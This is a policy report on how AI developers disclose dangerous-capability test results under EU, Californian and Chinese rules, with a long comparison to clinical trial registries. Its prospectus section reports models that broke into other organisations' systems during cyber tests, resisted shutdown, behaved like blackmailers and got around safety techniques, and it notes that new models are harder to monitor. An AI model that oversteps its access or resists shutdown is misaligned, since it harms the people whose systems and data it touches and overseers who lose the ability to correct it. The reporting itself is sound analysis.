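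Some efficient models fall below the computing threshold. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens (small chunks of text), with 37 billion of its parameters active at a time. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities, but it would first need evidence of them.

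Like California, the Commission might struggle to collect a fine from a company in China. It could order a model off the market, but it could not retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

European law may still have influenced DeepSeek. Concordia calls its report on V4 Pro a "systemic risk assessment", and the report's five areas closely match the Code's four risks, except that it separates biological and chemical weapons and leaves out nuclear and radiological ones. DeepSeek also calls its new policy a systemic risk policy. A company that expected questions from EU regulators would have good reason to commission a report in this form, though Concordia and DeepSeek may simply have borrowed convenient international terms.

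### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. Developers of models that were on the market before the rules took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The EU has since amended the Act through the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Enforcement against developers of general-purpose AI still began on schedule (Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026)).

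The AI Office can now demand documents, test models itself and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Torrey, which has $800 million in revenue, the maximum would be $24 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

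The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for an AI safety unit of 100 people. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

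The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission wanted to know how companies keep people or AI systems from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The concerns she described did not include missing public summaries.

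The Commission did pursue missing summaries of training data, which the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish whether or not they are necessary. Euractiv reported that many developers had published only sketchy information or none, and the Commission contacted those that had not posted the form. These gaps were easy to spot because the duty is unconditional. Nobody can identify missing risk summaries without first knowing which models needed one.

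The summer's security incidents then became the main concern. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Euractiv reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the AI Act, so the dispute may be about whether the notification or the blog post came first.

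On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the AI Office sent requests about the incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

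The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). OpenAI had publicly admitted that problem with Astra in September, and this disclosure may have helped the Commission ask a better question.

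Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Any case would have to deal with the Act's exemption for research, because both sets of incidents happened during testing. Lawyers have questioned whether the Commission can act on them. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code helps the Commission here, since signatories recognise that they should assess risk throughout a model's life, including before it goes on the market. But the Code is voluntary, and a court might not let it widen the Act's scope.

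Developers find many of their worst results during testing. If the exemption covers testing, a company could keep a dangerous result from the AI Office until it put the model on sale. If it never sold the model, it could withhold the result indefinitely.

### Mistral and the limits of the law

Mistral is the obvious company to examine to see whether strict European law leads developers to publish test results. It is based in Paris, releases many open-weight models and signed the Code. In July 2025, shortly before the Code came out, it joined dozens of other European companies in asking the EU to pause parts of the AI Act for two years.

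The Future of Life Institute gave Mistral an F in summer 2026, when the company had published almost nothing about dangerous capabilities and still had no safety framework. The institute stopped collecting evidence two months before enforcement began, so Mistral may have done more since. In August, Euractiv asked Mistral, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately.

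Mistral's main explanation, given to Axios, is that businesses using its open models choose the safety controls themselves. The Code, however, lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as a source of systemic risk, and calls for safeguards that suit the way a company releases its model, such as withholding the weights at first. If a Mistral model poses systemic risk, Mistral cannot leave the assessment to its customers.

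But its silence could be entirely lawful. Each of these explanations would fit the public record:

- None of its newer models poses systemic risk under the Act, so Article 55 does not apply to them.
- The model is older. Epoch AI estimated that Mistral Large 2 took about twice the threshold amount of computing, but Mistral released it in July 2024 and has until August 2027 to comply.
- The model is no more dangerous than a reference model, so the Code does not require a summary.
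- Mistral sent the AI Office a full report and decided that publishing a summary was unnecessary.

Alternatively, Mistral may owe a report or summary that it has not produced. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, because the Act's confidentiality rule covers the evidence. Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain under the Act, and the Code applies this rule to everything signatories send the AI Office.

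Mistral's case shows that a company can sign the EU's most demanding safety document and still tell the public next to nothing about dangerous capabilities. It doesn't show that strict law fails to make companies publish test results, because this law barely requires them to.

### Should the reports stay confidential?

The best argument for confidentiality is that the AI Office receives material no company would publish. Companies must explain in a Model Report where their safeguards fall short, which would help anyone trying to get past them. The report also describes future models, which would interest competitors. A company that publishes a bad result may also find it cited in a lawsuit, as OpenAI did in California, or in a politician's speech long after the company has replaced the model.

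Companies may still be less than candid in confidential reports, because the AI Office that reads them can also fine the companies. American aviation regulators dealt with a similar conflict by having NASA collect voluntary reports of safety problems, since NASA cannot punish pilots. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives companies some reassurance but does not make them immune from penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic submitted their first documents privately, and the AI Office still found them inadequate.

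Publication lets more people check a developer's work. When OpenAI's system cards lacked the risk tiers it had promised, the Midas Project noticed because both the promise and the cards were public. If both had gone only to the AI Office, one of its few evaluators would have had to notice. According to Uuk, three civil society groups wrote to EU leaders in November that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The AI Office now takes complaints and whistleblower reports, but members of the public can hardly complain about problems in a report they haven't seen.

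Governments outside the EU also have an interest in the Model Report. A model sold in Europe is usually available in Brazil or India too, where officials have no right to see the report. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the AI Office to use what it learns in international discussions, while respecting trade secrets and security.

Security is a strong reason to withhold transcripts and details of safeguards, but a much weaker reason to withhold the result itself. A would-be attacker learns little from reading that a closed model reached its developer's biology threshold and that filters now block most dangerous requests. Disclosing the same result for an open-weight model is riskier, because the attacker learns which model to download. Even then, secrecy protects the public only until someone else tests the model, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 within weeks.

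## Which legal, commercial and cultural conditions go with disclosure

Law explains only part of what AI developers disclose. Companies mostly run the tests that a law requires, but companies under the same law publish very different amounts, and some of the frankest reports disclose more than any law requires. Commercial incentives explain some of the rest. Chinese laboratories may see safety mainly as following government rules, although the evidence for this comes from conversations at a single conference.

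### The main cases side by side

| Case | Who learns the result | When | How much | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System cards from Anthropic and OpenAI | The public | Usually on release day | Scores and some failures, chosen by the company | Evaluators the company admits |
| Summaries under California's SB 53 | The public | By release day | As much detail as the company chooses | The attorney general, through an investigation |
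| Model Reports under the EU's Code | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | At market launch or up to 15 business days later | All relevant results, with sample transcripts | The AI Office |
| China's filing system | The internet regulator | Before a public chatbot opens | Content tests, with little on dangerous capabilities | Officials, who try the model |
| CAICT's tests | The public, usually without the models' names | After release | Mostly averages over several models | Hardly anyone outside CAICT |
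| DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested by Concordia | The public | 15 weeks after release | Results in five areas of risk | Anyone able to run the weights |
| GLM-5.2, tested by CAISI | The public | About a month after release | Results on cyber capability and safeguards | Anyone able to run the weights, for the public tests |
| Mistral's models | Possibly the AI Office | Unknown | Almost nothing in public | Anyone able to run the open weights |

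The AI Office receives the most detail, while the open-weight models are the easiest for outsiders to check.

### What legal duties explain

Google and xAI were already publishing test results for named models in 2025, before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so duties to publish are probably not the main reason American developers report bad results. Both companies published weeks late. The law may since have made companies more punctual, but two late reports are too few to tell.

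SB 53 presumably covers Anthropic, Meta and xAI, but the Future of Life Institute graded their risk assessments C+, D+ and D- respectively. Anthropic has also published information that no law specifically required. In its 186-page periodic risk report, it raised its estimate of the risk that a model would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", according to SiliconANGLE. The company attributed the increase to recent incidents in its cyber tests.

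The same report describes an embarrassing security failure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors exploited a flaw to access models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could access Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. California requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, but Anthropic's promise of a regular risk report was voluntary.

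Chinese developers also do roughly what their law asks. They run content tests because they need a filing number to open a public chatbot. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that its reviewers had commended several safety practices that Chinese rules require, and it mentioned binding rules on content labelling and incident reporting. No Chinese rule requires a biology test, and few Chinese developers publish one. The law could explain this pattern well, but so could a low level of interest in such tests among the companies.

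A duty to report privately could discourage publication, because executives may feel they have done enough once the authorities know. Mistral and most Chinese developers are consistent with this, but OpenAI and Anthropic signed the same European Code as Mistral and still publish long system cards.

Some developers may also report privately without a formal duty to do so. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* says Chinese developers are in regular informal contact with regulators. One of its writers expects a developer with a model as capable as Mythos to seek informal approval before release, for fear of a crackdown, though the same writer notes that Z.ai and Moonshot seem to have released GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 without close scrutiny.

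The effect of sanctions on disclosure is harder to trace. The US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, and the company still reported its models' intrusions into real systems the following month. But the June order was a poor test of whether punishment deters publication, because Anthropic and the government were already in a separate dispute. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. While Anthropic's staff were in Washington arguing against the June order, the Department of War announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models (Fortune, 2026). Another developer could easily conclude that Anthropic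 was punished for its dispute with the Pentagon rather than for its disclosures, and continue publishing.

### Why silence should unravel

Economists have a standard argument that companies will voluntarily disclose even poor results. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. Suppose companies' products have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a company can prove its score at no cost. Buyers pay more for a safer product. If a company doesn't disclose its score, buyers assume it is the average for all the companies that don't disclose.

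If every company is silent, buyers assume each has the average score of 50, so any company above 50 gains by publishing. Once those companies have published, the average among the silent ones is 25, so companies between 25 and 50 publish too. The average then drops to 12.5, and this continues until all but the worst company have disclosed, because each wants to avoid being mistaken for a lower-scoring one.

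Suppose that publishing costs a company the equivalent of 20 points. If every company scoring below 40 stays silent, buyers assume that silent companies score 20 on average. A company scoring 40 is also left with 20 if it publishes, so it does equally well either way. Only companies scoring above 40 therefore publish. The cut-off in this example is twice the cost, so at a cost of 50 nobody publishes.

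Disclosing the result of a dangerous capability test probably harms a developer most when the result is bad. California used OpenAI's own disclosures against it in court, and American politicians quoted old test results about DeepSeek after it had replaced the tested model. A safe company faces less of this risk, so bad results are even more likely to stay private than in the example.

The argument also depends on buyers knowing that the company has a result to disclose. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that without this knowledge some companies may stay silent, even if publishing is free. Suppose half the companies never run the test and their products are, on average, as safe as the others. Buyers then can't tell a silent company with a poor score from an untested one. The calculation now gives a cut-off of about 41. Buyers assume that a silent company scores 41, and every tested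 company with a lower score stays silent.

Asking a company directly can remove some of this uncertainty. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Zhipu, now Z.ai, said that its released flagship model was the same version that had gone through final safety evaluations. This indicates that Zhipu had run some tests, but not whether they covered cyberattacks or biology.

An even bigger problem is that many buyers have little reason to care. A travel company that uses a model to answer customers loses nothing directly if a stranger uses the same model to plan an attack on a hospital. Airbnb and DoorDash adopted Chinese open-weight models even though Chinese developers rarely publish safety results. Buyers may also disagree about what counts as a good cyber score, and they can seldom verify a closed model's score.

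### How people read silence

People may not be suspicious enough even when they have clear reason to be. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One participant, the sender, saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or stay silent. Another, the receiver, then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for an accurate guess, while the sender earned more when the guess was high.

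Senders usually revealed high numbers and often hid low ones, although in theory every sender with a number above 1 should reveal it. Hiding low numbers worked because receivers guessed too high when senders revealed nothing. Receivers became more sceptical if they learned the true number after each round.

AI companies' customers rarely get that kind of feedback. If a developer hides a bad biology test result, its customers may never find out. Large companies may be shrewder than the participants in an experiment, but the participants at least knew that the sender had a number to reveal.

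### What prospectuses tell investors

A company that sells shares to the public has a much stronger legal reason to mention bad news. In the United States, investors can sue over a material omission from a prospectus, the document that describes the company and its risks. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and that 93 of the 335 pages (about 28%) cover risks. SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages (at most 15%) to risks.

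The length of a risk section is a poor measure of candour, though. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk section and 15,600 in Meta's, but the second-longest, at 50,400 words, was from a quantum computing company.

Anthropic told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber tests, apparently the same incidents it had begun reporting in July. One model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed system settings and accessed somebody's personal information. Anthropic also warned that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways that resembled blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. According to Nolan, the company acknowledged that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques and that its ability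 to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models in the cyber tests pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Investors will find this more reassuring than its admission elsewhere that the models had been reckless, though the two statements are compatible.

Readers disagree about how frank the document is. Mills calls it "unusually candid". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down the danger "quite a lot" and tries to sound like a normal business. Both are partly right, because Anthropic describes specific incidents but presents the largest risks mainly as threats to its revenue and reputation. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second prospectus covering the risks to everyone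 other than investors.

A prospectus does not have to include test scores or identify the version tested, so it cannot replace a system card. A developer that sells shares may still publish no safety information elsewhere. Z.ai and MiniMax had not published safety frameworks when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Five months later, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and CAISI could find no safety results for it.

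A bad test result can also help a developer sell shares. Ortutay writes that AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. The Chinese technology site Leikeji argues that companies use reports of risky behaviour to show their technical depth to consumers and investors. It compares safety reports to AnTuTu, a benchmark that phone makers like to advertise. If Leikeji is right, we would expect Chinese developers to publish more such reports as their models become more impressive.

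### Open weights, low prices and scarce chips

Chinese developers have weaker commercial reasons to publish test results. Selling text models earns little in China, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The market is also crowded, and The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports that three more big companies from other parts of the technology industry have begun building their own models. A developer competing mainly on price has less money for tests, and customers are unlikely to pay extra for the results.

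Open weights help these companies win users cheaply. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how open models make AI inexpensive to use in factories, logistics and robots. Open weights also let a developer treat misuse as its customers' responsibility, as Mistral does, though Meta published a safety framework even though it released open weights.

China's poor domestic market could eventually encourage disclosure. Chinese laboratories increasingly depend on customers abroad, according to Graylin and colleagues, and some of those customers may have to justify their choice of supplier to their regulators. But so far, buyers such as Airbnb have not required published safety results.

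Several people at the Shanghai conference told Graylin that American chip controls undermine safety by leaving Chinese laboratories with less computing power for tests. This is plausible, since a company with too few chips will probably use them for its next model or paying customers before it uses them for tests. But Chinese companies want the United States to lift the controls, so they have a reason to make this argument.

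Some tests cost little. At the median of $168 a run, ten attempts by OpenAI's faster model on AISI's hardened network would cost about $1,700. Building the network or running a laboratory trial with human novices costs far more, but neither depends mainly on scarce chips. A lack of computing power does not prevent a company from publishing the results of a test it has already run.

### Is safety a compliance matter in Chinese laboratories?

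Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese frontier laboratories "generally treat safety as a compliance obligation" rather than a research priority of their own. People close to the regulators told Graylin that safety meant security and control of information. They paid comparatively little attention to chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. Developers followed government rules but already found them burdensome.

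A company with this attitude would run only the content tests that regulators demand, as most Chinese developers appear to do. The finding is fairly weak evidence because it comes from private conversations in July 2026, with no published list of questions and no count of how many people agreed. Nobody put the same questions to American laboratories, some of which might also describe parts of their safety work as compliance.

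Differences between Chinese organisations are also evidence against a single national culture. Shanghai AI Lab treats safety as an engineering problem throughout a model's development, according to Graylin and colleagues, and it names the models it tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Z.ai with being more transparent than its Chinese peers and with building some safety research into its products. DeepSeek paid for a report that it could not suppress. By the end of October, Concordia AI had also reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that the makers of Kimi had taken steps to curb its use in cyberattacks.

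American companies differ just as much. Anthropic publishes accounts of its own mistakes, while the Future of Life Institute criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone from criticising the company. OpenAI was the only company in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) to have published its full whistleblowing policy, and it did so only after journalists had revealed clauses that restricted criticism.

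Surveys might give better evidence than conversations, but companies tend to describe themselves favorably. A table by the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists xAI as having substantially implemented its safety framework, based on xAI's own survey answers. The next year, the institute found that xAI had no procedure for deciding whether to release a model that crossed a danger threshold.

Founders and company structure could matter more to disclosure than nationality. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people it affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This structure may encourage candour, or the founders may have chosen it because they already believed in that purpose.

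Apparent cultural differences may also be a response to law. Chinese regulators have spent three years checking chatbots for banned content, so a laboratory that equates safety with compliance may have learned what its government rewards. If so, its attitude could change quickly once the rules change. Chinese and Western companies also made similar promises in 2024, which suggests that their stated values are not very far apart. Carnegie Endowment (2025) called this a "surprising consensus" on the need for safeguards.

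### Too few companies to separate the causes

The nine Chinese companies in the SemiAnalysis count, the five American ones in the AI Safety Index and Mistral add up to only fifteen developers. That is far too few to separate the effects of law, business model and culture, especially because these conditions tend to occur together. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all fall under American law, keep the weights of their leading models private and are well funded. Most Chinese developers differ from them in all three respects.

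The leading American developers also have some of the most capable models, so they have more dangerous results to report, which could by itself explain much of the gap. DeepSeek had nothing like Astra's hacking result to announce for V4 Pro. But Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 were also highly capable, and nobody outside China's laboratories knows what their developers found before release.

The exceptions rule out the simplest explanations. xAI is American and publishes little, so American law and culture are not enough to ensure disclosure. Mistral signed the EU's Code and publishes even less. Z.ai published far more about GLM-5.3 than about GLM-5.2, which it had released less than three months earlier. China's culture and filing law can hardly have changed much in that time. Between the two releases, CAISI tested Z.ai's previous model, President Xi called for early warning of AI risks, and Z.ai built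 a more capable model. Any of these could have prompted the change.

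## Clinical trial registries: what happened when reporting became compulsory

Fifteen AI developers are too few to show the effect of a duty to publish, but thousands of clinical trials have been subject to one. In the first years after the United States made reporting compulsory, fewer than one in seven trials had results posted on time. By 2019, about two in five did. Under Europe's newest law, about half of the first trials due to report met the deadline. The US regulator can fine those who report late more than $10,000 a day for each trial, but its public record lists no fines.

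### Why medicine built registries

Sponsors, the companies, universities or hospitals responsible for clinical trials, used to decide for themselves whether to publish results, and many didn't. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2014 review in which 54% of registered trials had never appeared in a journal. Trials with statistically significant results, the kind that chance alone would seldom produce, had 2.8 times the odds of publication. Doctors who relied on journals therefore saw an unusually favourable sample of trials.

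Unpublished trials changed the assessment of reboxetine, an antidepressant that Pfizer had sold in Europe since the late 1990s. A German institute that assesses medicines for the public health insurance system asked Pfizer for all its trials of the drug, but the company at first did not provide them all. When the institute received the full set, it found that 74% of the patient data had never been published. Its assessors reported in the BMJ in 2010 that the published trials had overstated the drug's benefit over a placebo by up to 115%. Based on all the trials, they judged reboxetine ineffective and potentially harmful.

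By then another set of hidden trials had led to a lawsuit. In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, accused GlaxoSmithKline of concealing trials in which its antidepressant paroxetine had not helped children. The company settled that August for $2.5 million and agreed to post its trial results online.

### How registration exposes a missing result

Suppose a company runs six trials of a heart drug and publishes only the two in which the drug beat a placebo. A doctor who searches the journals finds two successful trials and has no reason to suspect that four more exist. If the company had to enter every trial in a public registry before treating the first patient, the doctor could check the registry and see that four trials had no published results.

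The four gaps would not prove that the drug had failed, because some of the trials might still be running and a researcher might have been too busy to write one up. A registry therefore needs to record when each trial ends, and a law has to set a reporting deadline based on that date. After the deadline, anyone can see that a missing result is overdue, even without knowing what the result is.

Registration is much less effective when it comes late, because sponsors can leave out trials that are already going badly. *Counting Clinical Trials* (2024) cites research showing that sponsors registered a large proportion of trials only after the trials had started.

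Medical journals did more than anyone else to make registration normal. In September 2004, weeks after the GlaxoSmithKline settlement, a committee of editors from leading journals announced that they would not publish a trial unless its sponsor had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began after 1 July 2005, and sponsors of trials already under way had until that September to register. Between May and October 2005, the number of trials on the American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714.

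The journals' rule almost certainly caused most of this jump. The number of trials under way can't have grown by 73% in five months, and registrations surged just as the deadline arrived. Few other causal effects in this field are as well established.

The rule works because a sponsor has to decide whether to register a trial before it knows the result. Any sponsor that might want to publish in a good journal has to register, including for trials that later disappoint. But journals can't force a sponsor that gets a bad result to publish it. Registration makes it possible to see that results are missing, but another measure is needed to get them reported.

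### The American law and the first counts

Congress ordered a public trial registry in 1997, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, opened ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000. Sponsors did not have to post results there until Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. Under that law, the sponsor of a covered trial must post its results within 12 months of the day researchers last examine a participant for the trial's main outcome.

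The law mostly covers trials of drugs and devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, and excludes the earliest phase of testing in people. The Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* says that a trial of a surgical technique or a talking therapy would probably be exempt. A sponsor can get a certificate that postpones its deadline by up to two years, for example if the FDA has not yet approved the product.

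*Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues, 2015), the first large count, used an algorithm to identify 13,327 trials that had ended between January 2008 and August 2012 and that the law very likely covered. Sponsors had reported results for only 13.4% of them within 12 months of the trial's end, and for 38.3% by September 2013.

These figures somewhat understate compliance because the algorithm included many trials that did not have to report. Anderson and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that about 45% of the industry-funded trials were exempt, compared with 6% of NIH-funded trials and 9% of those funded by other government or academic bodies. Removing exempt trials in those proportions raises the on-time rate only to about 20%, even if we assume that every on-time report came from a trial the law covered.

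For a decade, sponsors and researchers disagreed about which trials the law covered. The government settled most of these disagreements with the Final Rule, a detailed regulation that took effect in January 2017. It tied each condition for coverage to a specific field on the registry, so outsiders could work out which trials were due to report results.

*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, Lancet, 2020) applied these definitions to the whole registry. By 16 September 2019, 4,209 trials were due to report results. Sponsors had reported 1,722 of them on time (40.9%) and 964 late, leaving 1,523 with no results. The median trial took 424 days to report, 59 more than the law allows.

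An earlier study found that 13.4% of trials reported results on time, and a later one, done after the Final Rule, found 40.9%. These figures don't show that the rule tripled the rate, because the studies used different definitions and the earlier one included thousands of exempt trials. The rate also stopped rising in July 2018, only six months after the first trials under the new rule became due. Clearer rules probably helped, though nobody has measured by how much.

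The latest official figure uses yet another measure. The FDA announced in spring 2026 that 29.6% of the studies very likely to be covered by the reporting requirement had no results on the registry. About 70% therefore had posted some results, compared with 64% in the Lancet study, a modest gain in more than six years. The FDA did not say how many of the results had arrived on time. *Counting Clinical Trials* cites a 2021 paper which found that sponsors of roughly 60% of trials still missed their deadline.

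### Fines that nobody has paid

Under the 2007 law, the FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day for each late trial. Inflation adjustments had raised the maximum to $12,103 by the time of the Lancet study, or about $4.4 million for a trial one year overdue. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion by September 2019. That is an upper limit, because the FDA must send a formal notice and wait 30 days before fining anyone, and the researchers assumed strict enforcement throughout.

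The FDA begins enforcement with a warning letter called a Pre-Notice. It had sent 232 since 2013, or about 18 a year, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. At that pace, writing to the sponsors of all 1,523 trials that had no results in 2019 would have taken about 85 years. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, asked the FDA to send at least 250 a year and to fine sponsors who ignored them, according to the FDA's reply (2024). The FDA did not adopt that target, since its total two years later was still only 232.

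If a sponsor does not respond adequately, the FDA can send a Notice of Noncompliance. A table on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight such notices by July 2026, the earliest from April 2021, and its column for fines was empty. Columbia Gorge News reported in April that none of the FDA's notices had led to a civil penalty. In October the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*).

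The FDA told DeVito and colleagues in 2018 that it aimed for "voluntary compliance" and would concentrate on high-risk trials and repeat offenders. This is a reasonable policy in principle for a regulator with limited staff, but a sponsor deciding whether to spend days preparing a results entry could see that others had ignored the law for years without penalty. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors* lists criminal action and the loss of government research grants among the FDA's other sanctions.

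We can't tell from this record whether fines would work, because the FDA has never tried them. DeVito and colleagues believe compliance will improve only when regulators routinely impose fines. They may be right, but European sponsors' compliance improved a good deal without fines.

### Europe's first results register

The EU's first reporting duty was broader and simpler than the American one. Under guidelines from 2012, sponsors had to post results for nearly every drug trial on the EU Clinical Trials Register, including trials that had finished years earlier. Most trials in the earliest phase were exempt. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) was late with the software, so the final deadline slipped to 21 December 2016. The guidelines gave regulators no formal way to punish a sponsor who missed it.

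Goldacre and colleagues checked the register in January 2018 and found 7,274 trials whose results were definitely due, of which 49.5% had reported them. This figure includes late results, so the right comparison is with the 63.8% of American trials that had reported at any time, not the 40.9% that had reported on time.

The true reporting rate was probably lower than 49.5%, because many sponsors had left out the date on which a trial ended. The register listed 11,531 trials as finished in every country where they took place, but 3,392 of them (29.4%) had no end date. Goldacre and colleagues excluded these because they couldn't tell whether the results were overdue. Of the undated trials that would otherwise have qualified, only 22% had posted results. If results were due for all of these trials, the overall rate would fall to 41%.

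A sponsor could therefore stay off a list of late reporters by leaving the completion date blank. There is no sign that many did so on purpose, but the gap made careless sponsors look better than those who carefully filled in the date. American law handles this more sensibly by counting the deadline from the originally expected completion date if the sponsor has not entered the actual one, so an outdated entry counts against the sponsor.

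The Bennett Institute points out that staff at the American registry know which trials the law covers but do not publish the list, so outsiders have to infer it from other fields in the registry. DeVito and colleagues excluded doubtful cases to avoid wrongly accusing anyone.

By May 2021, about 70% of the trials due to report results on the European register had done so, up 20 percentage points in just over three years. The number of due trials nearly doubled over the same period.

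### The new European registry

A stricter law, the Clinical Trials Regulation, took effect in 2022 with a new registry, CTIS. Sponsors have one year after a trial ends, or six months if children took part, to post a scientific summary and a summary for the general public (EMA, *CTIS public portal*, 2024). National regulators in 30 countries can now punish sponsors that miss these deadlines.

The first 234 trials due under the new law did little better than trials under the old one. Bruckner, in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, describes the study he led, which found that sponsors had fully reported 116 trials on time (49.6%) and 20 late. The other 98 lacked some or all of the required results. A letter to the EMA from 20 health groups, which Health Action International (2026) coordinated, breaks down the 98:

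| What was missing | Trials |
|---|---|
| Any scientific results document | 47 |
| The number of participants, results for the main outcomes, or both | 47 |
| Only the summary for the general public | 4 |

Some of the 47 inadequate documents stated that nobody had analysed the results. Others had important outcomes blacked out, and a few did not make clear whether any patients had taken part. Bruckner concluded that researchers could upload "literally any junk in PDF format" because regulators never looked inside the files.

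This is an early and fairly small sample. The registry holds more than 8,400 trials of the same kind, most of them still running or only recently finished, and sponsors may get better at using it.

The 20 groups wrote on 15 June 2026, and European regulators replied on 2 July in the EMA's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026). According to Bruckner's *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (2026), by November the EMA was publishing the share of due results that were missing, which had fallen below 10%. The registry also sends sponsors automatic reminders before and after each deadline.

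The drop below 10% is encouraging. The fairer comparison is with the 47 of 234 trials (20%) that had no document at all, rather than with all 98 failures (42%), because regulators do not appear to check whether a document contains what the law requires. In the study, a quarter of uploaded documents lacked essential results. If that were still true, only about two thirds of due trials would have usable results. Extensions also complicate the comparison because outsiders can't see all of them. This may be why a team in Poland that tracks the same registry gets a different compliance rate from the EMA's.

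The table puts the main counts together.

| Registry and date | Trials due | Reported on time | Reported at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, trials ending 2008–2012 | 13,327, many of them exempt | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| United States, September 2019 | 4,209 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| United States, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | About 70% |
| EU, old register, January 2018 | 7,274 | Not measured | 49.5% |
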